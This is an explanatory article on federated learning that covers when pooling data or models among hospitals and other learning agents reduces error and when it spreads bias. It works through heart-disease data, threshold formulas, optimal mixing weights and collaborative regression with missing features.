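# Pooling knowledge among biased learning agents: when cooperation improves each agent and when it spreads bias

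## What is a biased learning agent, and what can agents pool?

A learning agent is a program that gets better at a task by fitting a model to data, or by acting and observing the results. Agents that face related tasks can pool what they have learned by exchanging records, model parameters, predictions or experience, which each agent uses to adjust its own model. Much of the research on pooling belongs to federated learning, where hospitals, banks or phones train a model together while their data stay in place, or to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where the agents learn by acting. Pooling can correct mistakes that an agent would never find in its own data, but it can also spread one agent's mistakes to all the others. Which of these happens depends a good deal on what each agent lacked to begin with.

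### Four hospitals, four deficits

A medical dataset shows what agents can lack. Aha (1988), in *Heart Disease Databases*, documented the records of 920 patients whom cardiologists had examined for coronary artery disease at four sites. Each site can be treated as an agent that has to predict whether a patient has the disease from age, chest pain, blood pressure and some test results. *FLamby* (2022), a collection of medical datasets for testing federated learning, turned the four sites into a benchmark, and the last column gives the number of records left after its cleaning.

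| Site | Patients | Share with heart disease | Records after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 303 | 45.9% | 303 |
| Budapest | 294 | 36.1% | 261 |
| Zurich and Basel | 123 | 93.5% | 46 |
| Long Beach | 200 | 74.5% | 130 |

The Swiss agent has only 46 usable records, 30 for training and 16 for testing. A model fitted to 30 people will pick up chance patterns in that sample, a problem that more Swiss patients would fix.

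More patients would not fill in the Swiss hospital's missing features. Every Swiss cholesterol value in the files is a zero, which *GraphInfer* (2026), a description of software for mapping which variables depend on which, treats as a missing value. *FLamby* kept cholesterol as a feature and still ended up with 46 Swiss records, so it must have treated the zeros as measurements. The gaps vary by hospital, and 297 of the 299 complete records come from Cleveland. One test result, the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy, is missing for 611 of the 920 patients. *Fed-ReMasker* (Papathanail, Poursoleymani and colleagues, 2026) points out that such gaps are common in multi-centre research because centres follow different protocols, and that whole features can go unobserved at some centres.

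Discarding the incomplete records is a poor solution because it leaves almost only the records from Cleveland. On the complete records, *GraphInfer* links the diagnosis directly to maximum heart rate but not to sex, cholesterol or chest pain during exercise. On all 920 records, the heart-rate link disappears and the other three appear. However, the larger analysis assumes that the missing values are missing at random given the centre and the other measurements.

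Labels are the answers a model has to learn, here "ill" or "healthy". Switzerland's are badly unbalanced, with only eight healthy patients out of 123. A model that called everyone ill would be right for 93.5% of them. This useless model would look better than a published rule derived from logistic regression, for which Aha lists an accuracy of 81% at the Swiss site.

The remaining deficit is partial coverage. An agent's coverage is the set of situations and actions in its experience, and none of the four heart agents has data on people who are never referred to a cardiologist. The problem is sharper in *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from an Amsterdam hospital and a British trial of blood donors. The hospital measures iron stores when a doctor sees a reason to, so its records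 are skewed towards severe cases. The trial tested every donor but excluded people with established anaemia, so its iron-deficient cases are mostly mild and hard to detect. Iron deficiency was present in 2.8% of the hospital's training samples and 19.5% of the donors'.

A related problem is partial observation, where the agent encounters a situation but sees only part of it. For example, a cholesterol value may be missing, or a robot's camera may point forwards and miss what is behind it.

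Hospitals differ in much the same way in larger and newer records. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) used records from 49 American hospitals with between 808 and 5,499 stays each. Across hospitals, death rates ranged from 5.3% to 17.5%, and the share of stays with a given laboratory test in the first day ranged from 26% to 89%.

### Three meanings of "bias"

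Statisticians divide an agent's error into random and systematic error. Random error comes from which cases the agent happens to sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Systematic error, the oldest technical meaning of "bias", remains however much more data of the same kind the agent collects. With 30,000 patients instead of 303, the Cleveland agent would know very precisely that about 46% of its patients are ill, but it would still make the systematic error of expecting 46% in Zurich. The same expectation is correct in Cleveland, so an error is systematic only relative to a particular population.

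The literature on federated learning also uses "bias" in other senses, and often mixes them. Benmalek and Seddiki (2024), in *Bias in Federated Learning*, define bias as any systematic error that can lead to unfairness, discrimination and poor performance on certain subgroups, which ties a statistical property to a social harm. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, use "bias" only for a difference in performance between demographic groups, and "fairness collapse" for performance that grows more uneven across agents.

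A fairness gap is a difference in a model's rate of favourable predictions between social groups. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, measure it in two ways. Write $f(X)$ for the model's prediction, $+$ for the favourable one, $A$ for a person's group and $Y$ for the true label. The demographic parity gap compares the groups overall:

$$\Delta^{DP} = \max_{a,a'} \left| \Pr(f(X)=+ \mid A=a) - \Pr(f(X)=+ \mid A=a') \right|$$

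The equalized odds gap compares only people with the same true label, and takes the worst case over labels:

$$\Delta^{EO} = \max_{a,a',y} \left| \Pr(f(X)=+ \mid A=a, Y=y) - \Pr(f(X)=+ \mid A=a', Y=y) \right|$$

Both gaps range from 0, for a perfectly fair model, to 1, but a model can have no gap on one measure and a large gap on the other. Suppose that a clinic offers treatment to everyone whom the model marks as ill, and that 60% of its male patients and 30% of its female patients are ill. A model that never errs has an equalized odds gap of 0 and a demographic parity gap of 0.3, which it could close only by making mistakes. This favours equalized odds as long as the labels are accurate. If the clinic's doctors have been overlooking the disease in women, the labels already contain that bias, and a model with a perfect equalized odds score will reproduce it.

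Heterogeneity bias arises from differences between agents. It is the distance between the solution that pooling reaches and the best solution for a specified target. For example, the simplest shared model of the heart data is a single disease rate for everybody, which is 55.3% over all 920 patients. This rate is 38 percentage points too low for the Swiss agent and 19 points too high for the Hungarian agent. If the target is instead to fit the 920 patients as a whole, the rate has no heterogeneity bias.

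An agent can improve on one of these scales and worsen on another. When the Swiss agent joins the others, its random error falls and it starts to learn about cholesterol, but the shared disease rate shifts its predictions in the wrong direction. Fairness can also worsen while accuracy improves. In one of Chang and Shokri's experiments on US census data, pooling made the average agent more accurate but widened its fairness gap between men and women.

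### What agents can exchange

Raw data are the most complete information agents can exchange. If the four heart sites put their records in one place, they can use any method of analysis. In practice, privacy rules, institutional policy and the cost of a central database make this difficult, as Tertulino and colleagues note for hospitals.

Agents can instead send model parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This requires models of the same form and usually a common starting point. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images, and then averaged the parameters of each pair. The averaged network performed badly when the pair had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had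 a much lower loss on the full training set than either original network. Sharing parameters can also expose private data. If a simple model works from word counts, the non-zero entries in a phone's parameter update can reveal which words its owner typed.

Agents need less in common to share predictions. Two agents with different features and different kinds of model can still tell each other how likely they think a given patient is to be ill. In theoretical work, agents often share beliefs, meaning a probability for each possible state of the world. These probabilities leave out the evidence behind them, so a receiver may be unable to tell whether two agents that agree have looked at different facts or at the same one.

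Agents that act can share experience: records of what situation they were in, what they did and what came of it.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to pool parameters is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced for phones. Let agent $k$ hold $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, and let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss, a measure of error, of a model with parameters $w$ on that agent's data. The stated goal is to minimise

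$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w),$$

which is the average loss over everybody's examples. Round $t$ begins when a server sends the current shared model $w_t$ to the agents, or to a random selection of them. Each agent then takes a number of local steps. In every step it computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of its own data, that is, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves its parameters a little the opposite way:

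$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $b$ is the batch and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The agent sends its result $w_{t+1}^k$ back, and the server forms the next shared model as a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$$

In the heart data, the *FLamby* training sets have 199 patients from Cleveland, 172 from Budapest, 30 from Switzerland and 85 from Long Beach, so the weights are 41%, 35%, 6% and 17%. Suppose that local training sets some parameter to 0.2, 0.1, 1.0 and 0.4 in the four models. The shared model then gets the weighted average, 0.25. The Swiss agent starts the next round from 0.25, although training on its own data had given 1.0.

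If every agent takes a single step on all of its data, the weighted average is the same as one step on the pooled data, so the procedure differs from centralized training only in where the records are stored. Because communication is slow, agents usually take many local steps before averaging again. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

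When agents differ, this saving can bias the shared model. Suppose two agents of equal size share a single parameter and have losses $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}(w-1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $w = 0.75$, because the second agent's loss climbs more steeply, and averaging after every local step leads there. With very many local steps, each agent reaches its own optimum, 0 or 1, before every averaging, so the shared model stays at 0.5. The gap of 0.25 is heterogeneity bias relative to the common goal, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

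*Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) separates this error from a second one, caused by noise in gradients computed from small batches. Unless the loss is quadratic, this noise shifts the point where the procedure settles, even if all agents have identical loss functions. To a first approximation, the total bias is the sum of the two.

### Standalone, shared and centralized models

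To find out what pooling did for an agent, one needs three models. The standalone model $\theta_k$ comes from agent $k$'s data alone, the shared model $\theta_g$ from pooling, and the centralized model $\theta_c$ from training on the union of all the data. Chang and Shokri compare them on each agent's own kind of cases, since those are the cases on which the agent will use its model. If $M_k(\theta)$ is the error of a model on such cases, or its fairness gap, then

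$$M_k(\theta_k) - M_k(\theta_g) = \left[ M_k(\theta_k) - M_k(\theta_c) \right] - \left[ M_k(\theta_g) - M_k(\theta_c) \right].$$

The left side is the agent's gain. On the right, the first bracket is the value of the other agents' data to that agent, and the second is the error that the pooling algorithm added.

In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) predicted iron deficiency at 25 blood donation centres. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). Standalone models averaged 0.845, and federated and centralized models both averaged 0.872. Federated learning therefore improved the average score by 0.027, as much as centralized training did. Only one centre did slightly worse than it had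 alone, and it had the best standalone model. The federation was simulated. Its method also leaves each centre with its own model, so the result does not carry over directly to a single shared model.

Without the centralized model, a loss is hard to explain. In the two-site iron project of Zhang and colleagues, plain federated averaging lowered ROC-AUC from 0.947 to 0.938 at the Amsterdam hospital and from 0.856 to 0.843 among the donors. Perhaps the two populations should never have shared a model, or perhaps averaging was a bad way to build one. Nobody trained a model on the combined data, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The losses are also small, with overlapping confidence intervals, and they depend on the metric. Among the donors, balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on ill and on healthy people) rose from 0.734 to 0.772 while ROC-AUC fell.

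The comparison is also misleading if the models are selected or scored differently. Tertulino and colleagues found that federated training matched centralized training across their 49 hospitals when the same rule selected every model. They cite an earlier study that scored its federated models after the last round of training but its centralized model at its best point in training. In their own tests on the care units of a single hospital, scoring the last round instead of the best one lowered ROC-AUC by up to 0.084. The best of seven pooling algorithms never beat the runner-up by more than 0.008. An algorithm can therefore seem to add error that came from the scoring.

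The centralized model isn't the best an agent could have either. It avoids errors from averaging, but it still fits the mixture, so a centralized estimate of the disease rate would give the Swiss agent 55.3%, just as the shared estimate did.

### Agents that act

Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn when their actions influence what they will see next, unlike a diagnostic model, which only labels cases. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, such as a patient's blood values this month. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a dose of iron, and receives a reward $r$, a number that scores the result. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions in each state.

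A good policy collects a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

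$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\right],$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards that follow under the policy $\pi$.

An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning estimates them from experience. After each record $(s, a, r, s')$, the agent moves its estimate some fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

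$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

With a current estimate of 2, a reward of 1, a best next value of 5, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 5.5 and the estimate rises to 2.35.

In its basic form, with one table entry for each state and action, this update changes only the entry for the action that the agent took. A doctor's program that never tries the high dose therefore keeps its initial estimate for that dose, however long it runs under the same policy. Under partial observation, two patients may show the same blood values although only one of them is bleeding internally. The program then keeps a single Q-value for both, somewhere between the right value for one and the right value for the other.

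## When does an agent with few samples gain from pooling?

Pooling gives an agent more data, but some of that data describes other populations. If the agent only has to estimate an average, a few lines of algebra show which effect is larger.

### The threshold

Suppose $K$ hospitals each want to estimate the average haemoglobin level of their own patients, in grams per litre. Each hospital measures $n$ patients, and individual measurements vary around that hospital's true mean with variance $s^2$. Let $b$ be the distance between one hospital's true mean and the average of all $K$ true means.

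A hospital that works alone uses the mean of its own $n$ measurements. This estimate is right on average, so its expected squared error is just its variance:

$$E_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If the hospitals pool, they all use the mean of the $Kn$ measurements. The variance is now $K$ times smaller, but the estimate centres on the average hospital, which adds $b^2$:

$$E_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{s^2}{Kn} + b^2$$

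Pooling therefore has the smaller error when

$$b^2 < \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

The left side is the heterogeneity bias that pooling introduces, and the right side is the random error that it removes. If ten hospitals have 20 patients each and $s^2 = 100$, meaning a typical patient differs from the mean by 10 g/L, the standalone error is 5. Pooling lowers the error to 1.5 for a hospital with $b = 1$ but raises it to 9.5 for one with $b = 3$. The break-even distance is about 2.1 g/L. With 2,000 patients per hospital, it would be only 0.2 g/L.

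Pooling therefore doesn't always help an agent with a small sample. In the heart data, an estimate of the Swiss disease rate from 30 patients has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, while the pooled rate differs from the true Swiss rate by 38 points, so the Swiss agent should keep its own estimate. It might still gain from pooling other estimates, such as the effect of age, if age affects the heart similarly at all four sites.

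An agent usually doesn't know $b$. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, treat the agents' true means as random draws with variance $\sigma^2$. The average value of $b^2$ is then $\sigma^2(1 - 1/K)$, so the factor $1 - 1/K$ cancels and the rule becomes $n < s^2/\sigma^2$, regardless of the number of agents. In their example $s^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so the threshold is 10 samples. Pooling reduces each agent's expected error from 2 to 1.3 when three agents have 5 samples each, but doubles it from 0.4 to 0.8 when they have 25 each.

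Agents with different numbers of samples can prefer different partners. Suppose two agents have 5 samples each and a third has 25. The large agent does best by pooling with one small agent, which lowers its error from 0.4 to 0.39. The small agents prefer to pool with each other, which gives each an error of 1.5. A small agent that pools only with the large one has an error of 1.72, because the large agent supplies five sixths of the data and the average mostly describes its population. The only stable arrangement is for the two small agents to pool and the large one to stay out.

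In a test on real loan records, simulated lenders with less data also gained more from pooling. In *FedIncome*, Amed, Sen and Banerjee (2026) split the records of the American platform LendingClub by state to simulate 50 lenders that predict borrowers' incomes. Each lender trained a neural network alone and also took part in a variant of federated averaging that corrects for unequal numbers of local steps. On loans from the following year, pooling raised $R^2$ (the share of the variation in income that a model explains) by 0.152 for the 17 smallest lenders, which averaged 936 training records. The gain was 0.068 for the middle group and 0.027 for the 17 largest, which averaged 13,467 records.

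Four lenders lost from pooling. California, New York and Texas, with more than 25,000 records each, lost between 0.015 and 0.043. Hawaii, with only about 1,600 records, lost the most, 0.079. An unusual population would explain Hawaii's loss, but the experiment did not identify the cause. All the records came from one platform with the same definitions and procedures, so real lenders probably differ from one another more than these did.

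### The best mix

A hospital can also average its own estimate with everyone else's. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, worked out the best weight. Let $e_0$ be the error of the agent's own estimate, and $e_1$ the error of the others' estimate when the agent uses it for its own population. If the others' estimate gets weight $\alpha$, and the two samples are independent, the error of the mix is

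$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)^2 e_0 + \alpha^2 e_1.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{e_0}{e_0 + e_1}, \qquad e_{\alpha^*} = (1 - \alpha^*)\, e_0.$$

The best weight is also the fraction of the error that mixing removes. For the hospital with $b = 3$, $e_0$ is 5. The average of all ten hospitals includes this one, so the average of the other nine is slightly further from it, at 3.33 g/L. Their estimate has $e_1 = 11.1 + 0.56 = 11.67$, which makes the best weight 0.3 and the error 3.5, compared with 5 for working alone and 9.5 for pooling. Any weight above $2\alpha^*$, here 0.6, is worse than working alone, so plain pooling, which gives the other nine hospitals a weight of 0.9, does worse.

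In terms of the original quantities, with $A = \frac{s^2}{n}(1 - \frac{1}{K})$ for the threshold, the best mix has the error

$$E_{\text{mix}} = \frac{s^2}{Kn} + \frac{A\,b^2}{A + b^2}.$$

The table applies these formulas to ten hospitals with $s^2 = 100$.

| Patients per hospital | Alone | Pooled, $b=1$ | Best mix, $b=1$ | Pooled, $b=3$ | Best mix, $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11 | 8.0 |
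| 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.57 | 9.1 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 1.005 | 0.048 | 9.005 | 0.0498 |

Mixing improves most on the better of the two simple options when those options are about equally good. With plenty of data, the best mix is almost the same as working alone.

The best weight is above zero whenever the agent's own estimate has some random error. Grimberg and colleagues point out that this holds for any helper, even a fixed number such as 0, because pulling a noisy estimate slightly towards any value, which statisticians call shrinkage, reduces its variance more than it adds bias. An improvement from a small weight therefore doesn't show that the other agents know anything relevant.

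A more serious difficulty is that $\alpha^*$ depends on $b$. Guessing $\alpha^*$ too low only loses some of the gain, but guessing too high can make the error much larger than it would be without pooling. In one example from Grimberg and colleagues, both agents have 100 samples and their means lie half a standard deviation apart. The best mix lowers the error by 4%, while an equal mix makes it 6.75 times as large. In some settings, a safe amount of shrinkage can be calculated from the data. The James-Stein estimator does this when there are at least three means to estimate, and its expected total error is lower than that of the separate averages. It requires normally distributed, uncorrelated noise of equal variance, and the estimate of an individual mean can still be worse.

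If every agent knows its best weight, none gains by leaving to work alone. Donahue and Kleinberg calculate a case in which three agents have 30 samples each and one has 300. All four are above the threshold of 10 samples at which plain pooling starts to hurt agents of equal size. With optimal weights, the small agents' error falls from 0.333 to 0.280 and the large agent's from 0.0333 to 0.0326. The three small agents would still do slightly better by leaving together, which would lower their error to 0.278. If each agent can set a separate weight for every other agent, the small agents' error is 0.269 in the full federation, and no group gains by leaving.

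### One faulty agent, or a fault that all share

So far every hospital has measured its own patients correctly. Now suppose that all ten have the same true mean, but one has an analyser that reads 10 g/L too high. The pooled mean rises by a tenth of that, 1 g/L, for all ten hospitals.

With 20 patients per hospital, the nine sound hospitals still gain from pooling, which reduces their error from 5 to 1.5. Pooling stops helping them above 90 patients each, and with 2,000 each it raises their error from 0.05 to about 1.0. Pooling helps the faulty hospital most in both cases, reducing its error from 105 to 1.5 with 20 patients and from 100 to about 1.0 with 2,000. Without pooling, the faulty hospital's error stays high because more readings from the same analyser do not correct it.

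Pooling therefore corrects one agent's bias but spreads some of it to the other nine, which could be easy to miss in a summary of the federation. With 2,000 patients per hospital, pooling reduces the average error over the ten hospitals from about 10 to about 1, although it increases the error at nine of them.

The faulty hospital may also reject the correction. It can only test models on its own readings, and the pooled mean looks 9 g/L too low compared with those. If it picks whichever estimate fits its data better, it will keep its own. It cannot tell from the readings alone whether its analyser is faulty or its patients really have high haemoglobin, as people living at high altitude do. A method that lets agents keep their local differences will therefore preserve an error as readily as a real difference, unless someone has outside evidence, such as a reference sample of known concentration.

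Averaging cannot remove an error that all the agents share. If all ten analysers read 3 g/L too high, the error of a hospital with 20 patients is $5 + 9 = 14$ alone and $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$ after pooling. With a thousand hospitals it would be just over 9. Comparing results would not expose the problem, because the hospitals agree with one another. The pooled estimate from ten hospitals even looks trustworthy, because its standard error is 0.7 g/L although it is 3 g/L off.

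Between these extremes are errors that agents partly share, perhaps because several hospitals bought the same brand of analyser. If the agents' systematic errors have variance $\tau^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With $\tau = 3$ and ten hospitals, this is 0.9 when the errors are independent and 4.95 when their correlation is 0.5. In the second case, adding more hospitals could not bring it below 4.5.

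### Why one of two simple methods is nearly enough

The threshold for averages has a counterpart for a much wider class of models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, compared federated averaging with purely local training. They measured heterogeneity by $R^2$, the squared distance between the agents' best parameters and their average, which corresponds to $b^2$ above. This $R^2$ is unrelated to the $R^2$ of the lenders' models. They measured error as how much worse a model does on new cases than the best model for that agent.

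If constant factors are left out, the error of federated averaging is at most $\frac{1}{Kn} + R^2$ and that of local training at most $\frac{1}{n}$. These are the two formulas for the hospitals again. Chen and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm, however sophisticated, there is some problem with the given heterogeneity on which its error is at least of the order

$$\frac{1}{Kn} + \min\left(R^2, \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

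Federated averaging reaches this bound when $R^2$ is below about $1/n$, and local training reaches it when $R^2$ is larger. So one of the two is always minimax optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no method can improve on its worst case by more than that factor.

This is consistent with the hospital example, where mixing beat both methods, because the theorem is about how fast the error falls as data accumulate. A method that halves the error at every sample size has the same rate. For averages, mixing can at most halve the error, because the mixed error contains the term $A b^2/(A + b^2)$, which is never less than half of the smaller of $A$ and $b^2$. In the table, mixing comes close to this limit with 100 patients and $b = 1$, where it lowers the error from 1 to 0.57. A hospital would surely care about that difference, and Chen and colleagues warn that the omitted constants matter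 in practice.

They suggest training both ways and keeping the model with the lower test error. This works without knowing $R^2$, but an agent with 20 samples has few to spare for a test. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. The lower bound requires agents of similar size. The analysis assumes that federated averaging finds the exact minimum of the common goal, so it leaves out the bias from many local steps.

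The theorem has one version for the average agent and another for each individual agent. The individual version requires every agent's best parameters to lie within $R$ of the centre. If only the average distance is small, pooling can be optimal for the federation and still leave an outlier, as Hawaii may have been, worse off than it would be alone.

Chen and colleagues suspected that a method between the two extremes was optimal as well, but could not prove it. In this method, each agent $k$ trains its own parameters $w_k$ and pays a penalty for straying from a shared model $w_g$:

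$$\min_{w_g, w_1, \dots, w_K} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( F_k(w_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \| w_k - w_g \|^2 \right)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the agents train alone, and as $\lambda$ grows they converge on a single model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* that, under similar assumptions, the right $\lambda$ attains the lower bound for every agent. When the agents estimate averages and the loss is half the squared distance, the penalty produces exactly the mix described above, with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the mean of all ten hospitals. For the hospital with $b = 3$, the right $\lambda$ is 0.5. As with the mixing weight, the right $\lambda$ depends on how different the agents are.

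### Higher precision leaves fewer useful partners

A single measure of heterogeneity treats all partners alike, even when a few are much more similar to the agent than the rest. In *Sample Optimality and All-for-all Strategies in Personalized Federated and Collaborative Learning*, Even, Massoulié and Scaman (2022) therefore use a separate distance for each pair of agents. Suppose an agent wants a model whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for its population. Another agent is close, roughly, if its own best model would meet that standard. Even and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants, no algorithm can reduce the number of samples the agent needs by a factor larger than the number of close agents, including itself. A linear speedup, where $K$ agents each need one $K$-th of the samples, is possible only if all $K$ are close.

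Weighted gradient averaging attains this bound. At every step, each close agent uses fresh data of its own to compute a gradient of the loss at the first agent's current model. The first agent updates its model with the equally weighted average of these gradients and ignores those from all other agents. The guarantee requires the close agents' expected gradients to be similar to the first agent's at every possible model, which is a stricter condition than having similar best models.

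Partners drop out as the target gets stricter, because the definition of "close" depends on $\varepsilon$. In a test problem from Even and colleagues, 100 agents each estimate the probability of an event, and the true probabilities are spread from 0 to 1. The loss is half the squared distance. For an agent in the middle of the range, about 28 agents are close enough at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but only about three, including the agent itself, at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Others can help it reach a rough estimate quickly, but it has to refine that estimate mostly with its own data.

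In simulations of this problem, a version of the method that serves all agents at once improved faster than agents working alone. Unlike a single shared model, it then approached each agent's own probability. The agents had to know the distances in advance, although moderate errors in them did little harm. If the distances are unknown, agents have to estimate them during training, as in *Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Personalized Federated Unsupervised Learning* (Ozkara, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

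### When noise is the only difference

In some theoretical results, pooling appears to benefit every agent. In *A solvable model for unsupervised federated learning*, Catania, Decelle and colleagues (2026) study students that try to recover a hidden pattern, a long string of plus and minus ones, from a teacher's noisy examples. A coupling term of strength $\gamma$ rewards the students for agreeing on the pattern, but they never exchange examples. Each student needs a minimum number of examples to recover any of the pattern.

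In the first scenario, all students receive copies of the same examples, each with its own random flips. The parameter $r$ measures the quality of a copy. A copy has no flips at $r = 1$, while each entry has a 15% chance of being flipped at $r = 0.7$ and a 25% chance at $r = 0.5$. Catania and colleagues coupled a student at $r = 0.7$ with one at $r = 0.5$. Both began to recover the pattern at the same number of examples, which was fewer than the better student needed alone. The better student would have gained more from an equally good partner. Simulations with patterns of 10,000 entries agreed with the theory.

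More students help further, up to a limit. For the teacher in this example, a lone student at $r = 0.7$ needs at least 0.26 examples per entry of the pattern. As the number of coupled students at this quality grows, the minimum falls towards 0.0625, the minimum for a lone student with perfect copies. Adding students averages out the flips, which differ from student to student, but it can't remove the teacher's own noise, which is the same in every copy, as with the error that all ten analysers had in common.

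The second scenario has no flips, and each student receives different examples. If two students have equally many, the formula that Catania and colleagues derive implies that each needs a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tanh(\gamma/2)}$$

of what it would need alone. This is 68% at $\gamma = 1$ and 51% at $\gamma = 4$. In the limit of very strong coupling, only the total number of examples matters, however unevenly the students hold them. A student with almost no data then recovers the pattern at the same moment as its partner.

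Catania and colleagues conclude that collaboration can be a fundamentally superior strategy for heterogeneous, noisy and scarce data. Their students, however, differ only in how much data they have or how noisy it is. All of them look for the same pattern, and the noise flips entries independently and with equal probability in both directions, so it blurs the pattern without pointing to a different one. In the hospital example's terms, $b$ is zero for every student, so the threshold rule favours pooling at any sample size. If the noise flipped the same entries in all of one student's examples, that student's data would point to a different pattern, and strong coupling would pull its partner towards those errors.

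## Can agents that each see part of the evidence recover the whole?

The hospitals in the last section all measured the same quantity, but agents often measure different things. In the heart data, the Swiss hospital has no cholesterol values, while other hospitals have them for different patients. How much that helps depends on what the agents send each other.

### What an omitted feature does to a regression

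Suppose an outcome depends on two features and some noise:

$$y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + \text{noise}$$

Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. With enough data, an agent that sees both finds the coefficients 2 and 3. An agent that sees only $x_1$ finds $2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 3.5$. When $x_1$ is one unit higher, $x_2$ is on average half a unit higher, so the coefficient on $x_1$ also includes half the effect of $x_2$. Likewise, an agent that sees only $x_2$ finds $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$. More data of the same kind would only make these two estimates more precise.

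For any number of features, let $\theta_{i+}$ be the true effects of the features that agent $i$ sees and $\theta_{i-}$ the effects of those it misses. Its regression converges to

$$T_i\theta = \theta_{i+} + \Sigma_{i+}^{-1}\Sigma_{i\pm}\,\theta_{i-},$$

where $\Sigma_{i+}$ is the covariance matrix of the features it sees and $\Sigma_{i\pm}$ holds their covariances with the missing ones. If the two sets of features are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and the omission does not distort the coefficients.

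For predicting $y$ from $x_1$ alone, 3.5 is the best possible coefficient, and the true effect of 2 would do worse. But 3.5 overestimates the effect of $x_1$, which becomes a problem when the agents combine their results. If they add their predictions, they get $3.5x_1 + 4x_2$, which counts the overlap between the features twice. Leaving out the noise, this model has an expected squared error of 4.75, compared with 3 for the second agent alone.

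### Solving for the full model

A server that knows the correlation can undo the double counting. It looks for two effects, $a$ and $b$, that would have produced the agents' coefficients:

$$a + 0.5b = 3.5, \qquad 0.5a + b = 4.$$

The only solution is $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, which is the true model, even though neither agent saw both features. *Collaboratively Learning Linear Models with Structured Missing Data* (Cheng, Cheng and Duchi, 2023) turns this idea into a method called Collab, which works for any number of agents with any subsets of the features.

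Each agent first fits an ordinary regression to its own labelled data. It then sends the server its coefficients $\hat\theta_i$, the covariance matrix of its features, and $R_i$, the average squared error of that regression.

In the aggregation step, the server looks for the full set of effects that best explains all the local results:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i (T_i\theta - \hat\theta_i)^{\top} W_i\, (T_i\theta - \hat\theta_i), \qquad W_i = \frac{\Sigma_{i+}}{R_i}$$

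Dividing by $R_i$ gives less weight to agents whose features leave much of the outcome unexplained. In the distribution step, the server sends each agent $T_i\hat\theta$, the best coefficients for that agent's features. An agent with $d_i$ features sends on the order of $d_i^2$ numbers, regardless of how many patients it has.

An individual agent gains less than one might expect. In the example, the server sends the first agent the coefficient $2 + 0.5 \times 3 = 3.5$, which it already had. With more agents, there are more equations than unknowns, and the returned coefficients are usually less noisy than the agent's own. But the agent still doesn't know $x_2$ when it makes a prediction, which causes an error of 6.75 that pooled training cannot remove. The full model mainly helps someone who can see all the features at prediction time but has no labelled data on all of them.

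Collab also needs the covariances between features that different agents hold, so somebody must have records that contain both features in each pair, though these records don't need labels. The method assumes that the same linear relationship holds everywhere, so it treats a real difference between hospitals as noise.

Under these assumptions, and with normally distributed features and large samples, Cheng and colleagues proved that no method that uses only the features and the local regressions can beat Collab. A method that also uses every agent's labels might. In the case they analysed, with many agents and a small random share of features missing, its variance could be no lower than a quarter of Collab's. They also compared Collab with imputation, in which the server collects all the raw records and fills each gap with its expected value given the other features. Even with the best weights,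 imputation has the same large-sample error as Collab.

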